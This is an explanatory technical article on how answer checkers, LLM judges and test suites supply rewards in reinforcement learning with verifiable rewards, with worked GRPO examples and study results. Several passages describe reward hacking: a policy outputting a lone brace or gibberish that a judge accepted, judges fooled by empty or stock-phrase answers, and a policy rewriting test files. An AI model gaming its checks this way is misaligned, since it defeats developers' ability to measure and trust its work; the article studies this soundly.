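# Human-written verifiers and answer checkers in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

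## How an automatic check becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program check each of the model's attempts at a problem and using the result as the reward. Developers use it mainly for tasks whose results a computer can test, such as a mathematics problem with one final answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces that network with an ordinary program. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a preprint survey of 58 studies, that RLVR is now the basis of most open reasoning models.

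The check runs automatically, but people prepared most of what it relies on. They solved the problems and stored the answers, or wrote the tests, and they decided which ways of writing an answer the program would recognise.

### One training step

The model being trained is called the *policy*, and each complete attempt it makes at a problem is a *rollout*. The dataset includes a *reference answer* for each mathematics problem. A program called the *checker* (many papers call it a verifier) accepts or rejects each rollout by comparing it with the reference answer. The *reward* is a number based on that result, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

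Suppose a problem asks for the probability that the total of two fair dice is a multiple of 3. Twelve of the 36 outcomes qualify, so the reference answer is 1/3. The training software sends the problem to the policy with an instruction to put the final answer in a marked place, such as a box. The policy writes several rollouts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. In some, it counts the outcomes correctly; in others, it treats the eleven possible totals as equally likely and gets 4/11. An extraction routine pulls the final answer from each rollout, and the checker compares it with 1/3, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy's parameters, and the cycle repeats with other problems.

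*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first reasoning models, describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 rollouts per step. A separate module checked the rollouts, with a common interface for answer matchers, code executors and format checkers. The module did not need to load a model into GPU memory, but it was slow, so the engineers scheduled it to overlap with the generation of new rollouts.

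In this basic form, the checker examines only the end of the rollout and ignores the reasoning before it. A rollout with the unsound argument "every third whole number is a multiple of 3, so the answer is 1/3" earns the same reward as one with a careful count, even though the totals of two dice are not equally likely. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is an error if the designer meant the reward to cover valid reasoning, but not if it was meant to cover only the final answer.

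### From eight verdicts to an update

A reward of 1 does not by itself determine how strongly the policy should change. Success on a problem that the policy nearly always solves carries little information, and success on one that it rarely solves carries a lot. Algorithms therefore compare each reward with what one would have expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the usual choice, trains an extra network to supply that expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant that uses less memory, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the other rollouts for the same problem supply it. Each rollout receives an *advantage*:

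A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. The software then raises the probability of the words in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To limit the change, GRPO clips how much one update can gain from shifting a rollout's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. Because the advantage only measures a rollout against the others in its group, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per problem than older methods used, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

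Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the dice problem and two are correct. A faultless checker gives two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, dividing by eight, is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the total positive weight on the two correct rollouts equals the total negative weight on the other six.

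Now suppose one of the two correct rollouts ends in "12/36", and the checker rejects it because it compares answers character by character. The mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.331. The remaining accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, more than before because fewer rollouts are accepted, and the other seven get −0.38. The rejected correct rollout is one of those seven, so its advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38. The update therefore makes a correct solution less likely, giving it the same negative advantage as the solutions that end in 4/11.

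If the checker rejects both correct rollouts, all eight rewards are 0 and equal the mean, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The problem then contributes no update apart from the drift penalty. The table also includes the opposite mistake, in which the checker accepts a wrong rollout.

| What the checker accepts | Mean | Std | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
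|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct rollouts | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One of the two correct rollouts | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Neither correct rollout | 0 | 0 | none | no update |
| Both correct rollouts and one wrong one | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

In the last row, the wrong rollout gets the same advantage as the correct ones, and theirs shrinks. The problem is worse when the policy cannot yet solve the task. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the checker accepts one, that rollout gets +2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the formula that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

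Groups with identical rewards are common even with a perfect checker. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls them silent groups and adds that a problem can still be important when its group is silent, since silence only means that the sample produced no contrast. Wrong rejections make silent groups more common. A policy that solves a problem a quarter of the time will fail on all eight independent rollouts in about 10 percent of groups. If the checker rejects half of the correct answers at random, the measured success rate drops to one in eight, and about 34 percent of groups are silent. With 16 rollouts, the share is about 1 percent without the wrong rejections and 12 percent with them.

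*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward and samples more problems until the batch holds only groups with mixed results. This keeps the batch useful but requires extra generation. Because the filter uses only the rewards, it cannot distinguish a problem that is too hard for the policy from one whose correct answers the checker cannot read.

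### How a checker can be wrong

A *false negative* is a correct attempt that the checker rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example used above, in which 12/36 is rejected because the stored answer is 1/3. A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts. If the developers of the dice checker allow answers within 10 percent of the reference to forgive rounding, the wrong answer 4/11 passes because it is only about 9 percent too large.

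Checkers differ in how often they make each kind of mistake and in whether those mistakes follow a pattern. The chance of a *random error* depends only on whether the attempt is correct. For example, a tired teacher might occasionally mark a right answer wrong. This could happen to any right answer, and pupils can do nothing to prevent it. A *systematic error* depends on some other property of the problem or the attempt. If a teacher marks every decimal comma as a mistake, pupils will soon learn to write decimal points instead.

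The distinction between random and systematic checker errors matters in training because the policy can adapt to systematic ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random noise as errors whose probability depends only on the true reward, so their rates stay constant throughout training. Systematic errors depend on the problem and the output, and their rates can change because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a preprint with experiments on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they built systematic errors into a checker for decimal arithmetic. One version rejected correct answers written in English, another accepted wrong answers close to the right number, and another accepted any output containing a chosen keyword.

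Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, an error that makes the verifier accept every answer containing a certain rare word does no harm as long as the policy never writes that word. Once a few rollouts contain the word, they receive positive advantages, so the policy learns to write it more often, and more rollouts then receive positive advantages.

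Much of the theory assumes random errors because this simplifies the mathematics. Cai and colleagues write ρ₀ for the false positive rate and ρ₁ for the false negative rate, so a wrong attempt earns ρ₀ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ₁. With 5 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, these averages are 0.05 and 0.80. The errors have shrunk the gap between wrong and correct attempts from 1 to 0.75, a quantity statisticians call Youden's J. The derivation requires both rates to be the same for every problem and every attempt. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers violate this, for instance when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely, and they treat the two rates as averages that describe the checker approximately. The 12/36 case also breaks the assumption, because a checker that compares characters will reject that answer every time.

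### Where the method came from

The term RLVR dates from November 2024, when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tülu 3*, a report from the Allen Institute for AI on training open models. They kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They had about 30,000 prompts: 7,473 school-level word problems, 7,500 competition problems, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can verify. They trained with PPO rather than GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced. They presented their method as a simplified form of earlier work on bootstrapping reasoning and on learning from code execution, and others had already applied the idea to mathematics alone. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on the word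 problems and from 42.0 to 43.7 percent on the competition problems, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 percent on the word problems. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward, but the verified reward alone worked better.

DeepSeek's January 2025 report, which *Nature* published that September, made reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards famous. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model. During that training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Later models have overtaken R1-Zero, but its improvement is still evidence that such a simple reward can work.

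DeepSeek gave two reasons for using rules instead of neural reward models on reasoning tasks. In its experience, neural reward models were susceptible to *reward hacking* in large-scale training, meaning that the policy earned reward by satisfying the scorer without doing the intended task. Retraining them also took more computing power and complicated the pipeline. DeepSeek still used reward models to train the later model R1 on general requests, where rules can't be used to judge helpfulness. It confined these preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure could lead to hacking. This evidence supports the claim that learned scorers are fragile, but it doesn't measure how often the rules themselves were wrong.

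The choice of rules also affected which problems the model trained on. *DeepSeek-R1* states that its mathematics data excluded proofs, because their correctness is difficult to determine, and that its 22,000 science questions were all multiple choice. Tasks that are this easy to check are scarcer outside mathematics and code. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reported that researchers were already trying to extend the method to other fields by the time the *Nature* article appeared.

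### Where human work and error enter

People's decisions and mistakes enter the training loop at four points: the reference answer or tests, answer extraction and its configuration, the checker itself, and the software that runs the checker. Gupta and Joshi identify nearly the same points, but their fourth covers only access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings.

If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rewards that wrong answer and rejects the correct one. If the person who prepared the dice problem had counted eleven equally likely totals, the dataset would hold 4/11, and a flawless comparison would reward only the rollouts that repeat the mistake. For programs, tests take the place of the reference answer, and they also have to be written. DeepSeek could not obtain the original tests for several thousand competition problems, so it had a language model write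 programs that generate test inputs. It then filtered the tests using submissions that had already been judged, removing invalid tests with the correct submissions and keeping tests that exposed flaws in the incorrect submissions.

How a checker extracts the answer from a response can have a large effect on the score. For the word problems, Lambert and colleagues took the last number in the response as the answer. Under that rule, the checker would read a response to the dice problem ending in "1/3, or about 33 percent" as 33. For the competition problems, they tried three extraction patterns in turn, because models often ignored the requested format. They found that this could raise the reported score for the same answers by up to 10 points compared with a single pattern.

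The checker then compares the answers. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a checker that matches strings may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. A programmer can add algebraic checks or a numerical tolerance, and each addition shifts the balance between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones, as the 10 percent allowance did with 4/11.

The software around a checker can make the reward wrong even when the checker is sound. Training systems stop a rollout when it reaches a length limit, and if the final answer has not yet appeared, the attempt usually counts as wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats the cutoff as an artifact of the training system and advises against giving such a rollout the full penalty. Lambert and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately penalized every unfinished response by 10 points to teach the model to finish. A more serious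 problem arises when the policy can write to the files that hold the tests, because it can then earn the reward by changing the tests.

DeepSeek justified skipping supervised fine-tuning by arguing that imitating human examples caps a model's performance at the level of those examples. RLVR lifts that cap, since a policy may reach 1/3 by a route that nobody has written down. But it cannot learn from a difference that the checker does not register, because two rollouts in the same group with the same reward receive the same advantage, even if one is much better. The checker's coverage and the people who wrote it therefore limit what a model can gain, though it is unclear how much. The limit may be loose, because checking is often much easier than solving, and a stored answer of three characters can reward an argument of many pages. However, DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because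 it had no dependable way to check them.

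## Checking a mathematical answer against a reference

A checker for mathematics must recognize that 1/2, 0.5, 50% and "one half" are the same number, which a character-by-character comparison would miss. Programmers have written *answer matchers*, programs that extract the answer from the response, tidy it and compare it with the reference in several ways. Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, is one of the most widely used. Matchers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one, so some developers add a *judge*, a language model that decides whether the two answers agree.

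### From a response to a verdict

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, describe the whole job as two functions, one inside the other:

E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a)

Here q is the question, r the response and a the reference answer. The inner function ε performs *extraction*. It collects the candidate answers in the response, scores how well each fits the question, and keeps the best one. The outer function ψ returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

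Rule-based tools use text patterns instead of scoring. A common pattern looks for `\boxed{...}`, a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematical formulas. This works when the policy boxes its answer as instructed. Chen and colleagues point out that patterns fail more often on the long responses of reasoning models, which contain intermediate results and sometimes an answer that is later replaced.

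*Normalization* then puts the extracted answer into a standard form. For mathematical expressions, Chen and colleagues list four operations: repairing small syntax errors, unifying notation, simplifying the algebra and making physical units consistent. Further rules for symbols treat the word "alpha" and the Greek letter as the same. What a matcher can normalize depends on which cases its programmers foresaw, and many matchers have no rule that turns "one hundred" into 100.

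The matcher often compares the two answers through a series of tests, ordered from least to most compute. It first tests whether the two strings are identical. If they differ, it tries to convert both to numbers and accepts the answer if they are close enough. If that fails too, it passes both expressions to an algebra library such as SymPy, which can show that (a + 5)(b + 2) equals ab + 2a + 5b + 10 by simplifying their difference to zero.

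Suppose a problem asks for the probability that the total of two fair dice is even. The reference answer is 1/2, and the policy ends its response with `\boxed{0.5.}`, putting the full stop inside the box. The table shows how two configurations of a hypothetical matcher handle this answer. Only configuration A removes trailing punctuation.

| Stage | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
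| Extraction | `0.5.` | `0.5.` |
| Normalization | `0.5` | `0.5.` |
| String comparison with `1/2` | different | different |
| Numeric comparison | 0.5 = 0.5, accept | `0.5.` is not a number |
| Symbolic comparison | not needed | parsing error |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |

In configuration B, the matcher fails to parse the answer, and the training system records that failure as a rejection even though the matcher has not found the answer unequal to the reference. The policy gets the same reward as if it had answered 0.7.

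### How far real configurations differ

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), a September preprint, measured such differences in four configurations. Two were Math-Verify's default setting, which looks for LaTeX, and a setting that looks only for plain expressions. The other two were a string normalizer descended from DeepSeekMath, which cleans both strings and compares them, and a cascade of string, numeric and symbolic comparison. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of these rewrites is therefore a false negative, and nobody has to adjudicate. The audit also included rewrites that deliberately change the answer, and it produced 307,420 verdicts across 43 kinds of rewriting in total.

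| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

The audit scored each configuration on the kinds of rewriting it is claimed to handle, so Xin's description of these as results on identical inputs is only loosely true. The string normalizer is not claimed to reduce fractions, so its score leaves out 2,062 unreduced fractions such as 12/36, all of which it rejected. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting accepted them all. If all four configurations are scored on the same 31,266 rewrites, Xin's counts give the string normalizer about 87 percent, level with the cascade, and Math-Verify's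 plain setting about 42 percent. The gap between the best and the worst hardly changes, but the string normalizer no longer leads.

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9 percent of the equivalent pairs, so a paper that names only the library has not specified its checker. Extraction differs just as much. When Xin left the answers inside their boxes, the LaTeX setting accepted 75.1 percent of them, the plain setting accepted 8.0 percent, and the string normalizer, which has no extraction step, accepted none. Xin does not count these as defects because each tool works as its programmers intended, but if a developer combined the wrong parts, the resulting checker would reject every correct answer.

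Most of the failures in the table have trivial causes. With `\frac{1}{2}` as the reference, both Math-Verify settings rejected `\frac{1}{2}.` with a full stop, while the string normalizer accepted it. The plain setting also rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}`, which prints the same fraction larger. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation tool accepted only about 94 percent of its own reference answers, and blamed LaTeX parsing, which is hard to improve. Xin's breakdown suggests that a few lines of code to strip spaces and punctuation would remove much of the error. The cascade's failures, by contrast, were all parsing errors. It was right on every equivalent rewrite it managed to judge, so it would benefit from a better parser but not from a better equivalence test.

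These percentages are useful for comparing configurations, but they do not estimate how many correct answers a training run loses. Xin, the sole author, ran no training, and the mix of rewrites comes from the audit's design rather than from how any model writes its answers. For example, a policy that boxes its answer will usually put the full stop after the closing brace, where extraction discards it.

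The audit also uncovered a false positive in the cascade. Its numeric stage has a *relative tolerance* of 0.0001, meaning that it accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.0001

For an answer that is off by one, the left side is 1 divided by the reference. With a reference of 9,999, this is about 0.00010001, and the cascade rejects the answer. With a reference of 10,000, it is exactly 0.0001, and the cascade accepts 10,001. Xin tried 1,287 off-by-one answers. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0 percent does not show this change at 10,000.

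A tolerance for rounding makes no sense for whole numbers, and the permitted error grows with the answer. If the reference is one million, the checker accepts anything within 100 of it. Wrong answers are most likely to be accepted on problems that ask for a count, since the answers can be large and off-by-one mistakes are common in counting. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number would fix this. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

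### Correct answers that matchers reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025, revised 2026), Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested matchers on answers that models had given. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training datasets, generated two responses to each problem, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each response as correct or incorrect. On a sample of 1,000 responses, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

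*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the matcher accepts. Precision was 0.98 or higher for every matcher on every dataset. The table gives recall on the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and includes a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset of general science questions.

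| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The average recall of 86 percent that Huang and colleagues report fits only the VERL matcher, which mostly compares strings. The other two matchers parse LaTeX and average 92 and 93 percent on the four mathematics datasets, so they reject about one correct answer in 14. On the science questions, even the best matcher rejected 42 percent of the correct answers.

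One rejected answer was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the reference used the symbol for "n choose 4". A better algebra rule could recognize that these are equal. Another rejected answer was 45°, where the reference was π/4. These are equal only because the problem asks for an angle, and the function ψ in the formula above takes the two answers as input but not the question.

Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving harder problems, whose answers tend to be long expressions that can be written in many forms. If so, a matcher that worked well for one generation of models will reject a larger share of correct answers from the next.

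*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked only at rejected responses. Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset four times. They checked the boxed answers with Prime Verifier, a matcher common in training software, which rejected 226,000 responses. Two language models then reviewed the rejections, and a response counted as correct only if both models judged it correct. By this test, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5 percent, were correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

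Their abstract wrongly describes the 38 percent as a share of all responses. There were more than a million responses, so 87,000 is less than 9 percent, roughly in line with the results of Huang and colleagues. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

The losses are larger when the training problems are hard. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult problems and re-examined the rollouts with language models. On average, about 20 percent of rollouts at each step were correct answers that Prime Verifier had rejected. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct rollout for half of the problems, while the language models found none for only 35 percent. The policy had therefore solved the other 15 percent at least once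 without receiving any reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a matcher's errors were strongly correlated within groups of eight rollouts, though the shared difficulty of the problem may explain part of this. If the matcher cannot parse the reference, it rejects every correct rollout in the group, and sampling more of them does not help.

### Letting a language model judge the answer

A language model used as a judge can identify 45° and π/4 as the same angle without a hand-written rule. Developers use such a judge either to replace the matcher or to review only the answers that the matcher rejects. Huang and colleagues call the second arrangement a hybrid verifier.

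Replacing the rule-based matcher with a language model changes the kind of error as well as the number. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers on the MATH-500 benchmark and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. The hybrid saves computing time by calling the language model only on answers the matcher rejects. It can recover correct answers that the matcher rejected, but it keeps the matcher's false positives, such as 10,001 accepted for 10,000, and adds a new one each time the language model accepts a wrong answer.

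Xu and colleagues built a small judge for this purpose, TinyV, which has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs only "True" or "False". They trained it on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Using it added about 6 percent to the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from Alibaba, averaged 54.5 percent on four benchmarks after training with TinyV and 51.8 percent after training with Prime Verifier alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version for mathematics, averaged 60.0 percent with TinyV and 57.2 percent without it.

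Most of that gain comes from one of the four benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. The general model improved from 58.6 to 68.7 percent on this benchmark. On the other three, its average rose only from 49.5 to 49.7 percent, while the mathematical model's rose from 55.3 to 56.9 percent. The matcher had also already failed on the training problems, which favours the judge. However, Xu and colleagues graded the other three benchmarks with Prime Verifier itself, so correct answers in a form it cannot parse earned no credit there. The experiment shows that the judge helps with answers that are awkward to write down, but it gives much weaker evidence that the judge improves mathematical ability in general.

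Several groups have tested how accurate judges are before using them in training. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, and at least two people checked every label. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8 percent of the responses correctly and GPT-4o 93.2 percent, but a judge with 1 billion parameters was right on only 44 percent. Math-Verify scored 83.6 percent on numbers, 72.0 percent on expressions, 19.4 percent on multiple-choice questions and 8.6 percent on answers in words. A program that rejected everything would score 50 percent on this balanced set, so false rejections alone cannot explain the last two scores. Yan and colleagues may have counted cases without a verdict as errors.

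The harder set, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o scored highest among the judges, at only 72.6 percent. Because 709 of the responses are wrong, a program that rejected everything would score 70.9 percent. Math-Verify scored 76.2 percent on numbers and 83.0 percent on expressions, better than every judge in both categories. A strict checker has an advantage when most answers are wrong, but the result also fits Yan and colleagues' observation that large models tend to accept incorrect answers. For problems with numerical answers, replacing rules entirely with a model judge could therefore make the reward worse.

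Chen and colleagues trained a family of judges, called xVerify, to give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. They collected responses from 19 models on 24 benchmarks, and GPT-4o labelled each response twice. People checked all the labels in the test sets. To prepare the judges for unusual phrasing, Chen and colleagues also rewrote the closing sentences of responses using more than 1,000 patterns. The judges range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy, including on benchmarks not seen in training.

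A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is a poor predictor of how well it works in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, using either Math-Verify alone or Math-Verify with one of several judges that reviewed the answers it rejected. The table lists each judge's precision and recall on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, along with the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The base model averaged 41.0 percent before training.

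| Judge reviewing the rejections | Precision | Recall | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 57.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.69 | 0.58 | 55.6% |
| general-verifier, a 1.5B judge from another group | 0.90 | 0.80 | 57.0% |

The judge with the lowest recall gave the best result, though the difference from general-verifier is small and these are the best checkpoints of runs that took about three days on 32 graphics processors each. Using this judge lengthened training by about a quarter. The fine-tuned version recognised more correct answers than the model it came from but added almost nothing to the score. After about 450 training steps, the rewards from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o considered correct fell. The policy had learned to output a single character,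 such as an opening brace, or a long string of gibberish, which this judge accepted. On Skywork-OR1, the policy scored 55.5 percent with the same judge, 58.7 percent with Math-Verify alone and 60.6 percent with general-verifier. General-verifier helped more on the science dataset, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers. It raised the score on a graduate-level science test from 41.4 to 45.0 percent, while the fine-tuned judge lowered it to 35.9 percent, slightly below the untrained model's score.

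A matcher rejects an opening brace that it cannot parse, but a judge always produces some verdict, and its input includes the text under review. This weakness extends well beyond one fine-tuned model. According to Gupta and Joshi, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Zhao and colleagues, found that judges can accept responses with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase that announces a solution without giving one.

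Huang and colleagues tested for this with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 61.6 percent of the fakes that imitated an explanation of an answer. The 72-billion-parameter version still accepted 37.8 percent of them, although the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size accepted none. General-verifier, which had caused no problems in mathematics training, accepted 28.5 percent. The untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge from the table accepted more than a fifth of the fakes in several categories. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover that such answers would be accepted. A judge that works in training with one policy may therefore fail with a stronger one.

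The xVerify judges resisted the fakes best. The 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1 percent of them in the main categories, and when Huang and colleagues used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that a misleading response has more chances to steer a judge that writes out its reasoning. That is plausible, but they compared only a few judges, which also differ in size and training data. They report the xVerify run's final score on only one benchmark, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where it reached 21.7 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for the best run in the table. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed data but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

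Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules have high precision and recall, and combining them with a judge elsewhere, preferably one that gives its verdict directly. Their figures support the combination for science questions, where the rules reject so many correct answers that even an imperfect judge can help. For ordinary mathematics, adding a judge brings a modest gain of about two points, which disappears if the policy learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts.

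### When the reference answer is wrong

Matchers and judges both rely on the reference answer being right. Shao and colleagues trained a model only on wrong reference answers and reported a MATH-500 score within 5 percent of the score from training on correct ones, which suggested that the references hardly mattered. In a later preprint from March, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) set out to measure how much wrong reference answers harm training.

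For an experiment on wrong references, Shao and colleagues collected answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did not match the dataset's own references. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers and found that 8 were correct. The answer matcher had rejected some of the correct answers because it did not recognise their form, and others because the problem had several valid answers and the dataset stored only one.

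To remove them, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all the correct answers to each problem, then used Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge to discard every supposedly wrong reference that matched one of these answers. They checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and revised its instructions, repeating this until a new sample of 100 contained no errors. A judge with a 3 percent error rate would produce such a sample less than 5 percent of the time. The procedure removed 16.4 percent of the data and left 12,769 problems with references that were almost certainly wrong.

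Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on various mixtures of correct and wrong references. When 10 percent of the references were wrong, accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data, and the gap grew with the share of wrong references, reaching 9.8 points at 100 percent. They found no error rate low enough to be harmless. A model trained only on wrong references did about as well as one rewarded only for putting something in a box. It beat the original model when each had one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

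The wrong references in this experiment were the model's own mistakes. Average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with correct references because the policy was rewarded for errors it already tended to make. A misprint in an answer key would rarely match what the policy writes, so the figures may not apply to every kind of wrong reference. Unrelated references can do even more damage, however. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as references, the trained model scored between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained one.

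Changing the training algorithm did not make up for wrong references. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half of the references wrong, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One variant, from Cai and colleagues, corrects the update for a known error rate, but it fell short even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true rate. The method assumes that every problem has the same error rate. In fact, the errors are concentrated in the problems with wrong references, where they affect every attempt, and an average rate doesn't identify those problems.

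In their mathematical experiments, Zhu and Kang re-checked answers only to remove correct ones from the set of wrong answers. They tested correcting the references outside mathematics, where it worked. They used BIRD, a dataset in which a model must translate a question into an SQL database query. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results, so a mistaken reference query has the same effect as a wrong reference answer in mathematics. Zhu and Kang re-examined 600 of the human-written examples and corrected 372 of them, or 62 percent.

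They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions of the 600 examples and tested them on questions whose reference queries had also been corrected. The models trained on the original references scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones. The method from Cai and colleagues did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO here either. Correction worked better than the formulas because someone looked at each question, which is the only way to learn which references are wrong. It was also slow, since one author proposed a correction for every example and another checked it independently, repeating this until the second was satisfied.

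## Checking programs with tests

A checker judges a program by running it and looking at the result, rather than by comparing its text with a stored solution, because two correct programs for the same task may not share a single line. The SQL checker in Zhu and Kang's experiment did this with database queries. For most programming tasks, the checker relies on a *test suite*, a collection of inputs with the results that a correct program should produce. Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but test suites often also accept incorrect programs. A suite covers only the inputs that its author wrote or a program generated, and the program being tested can be right on all of them and wrong on others.

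### From a test run to a reward

The training software takes the code out of the rollout and runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the program's running time, memory and file access. For each test, the sandbox supplies the input, captures the output and compares it with the expected output. A crash or a timeout counts as a failure. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the established recipe as running each program against hidden tests and rewarding the programs that pass.

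The sandbox can affect the test result. Chambon and colleagues wanted to reward fast programs, so they timed the same code repeatedly. On the machines that also handled training, its speed ranking among human solutions varied by an average of 41.2 percentile points, so they switched to a separate cluster that isolates each run. An ordinary correctness reward is less sensitive to timing, but a busy machine can still make a correct program exceed the time limit.

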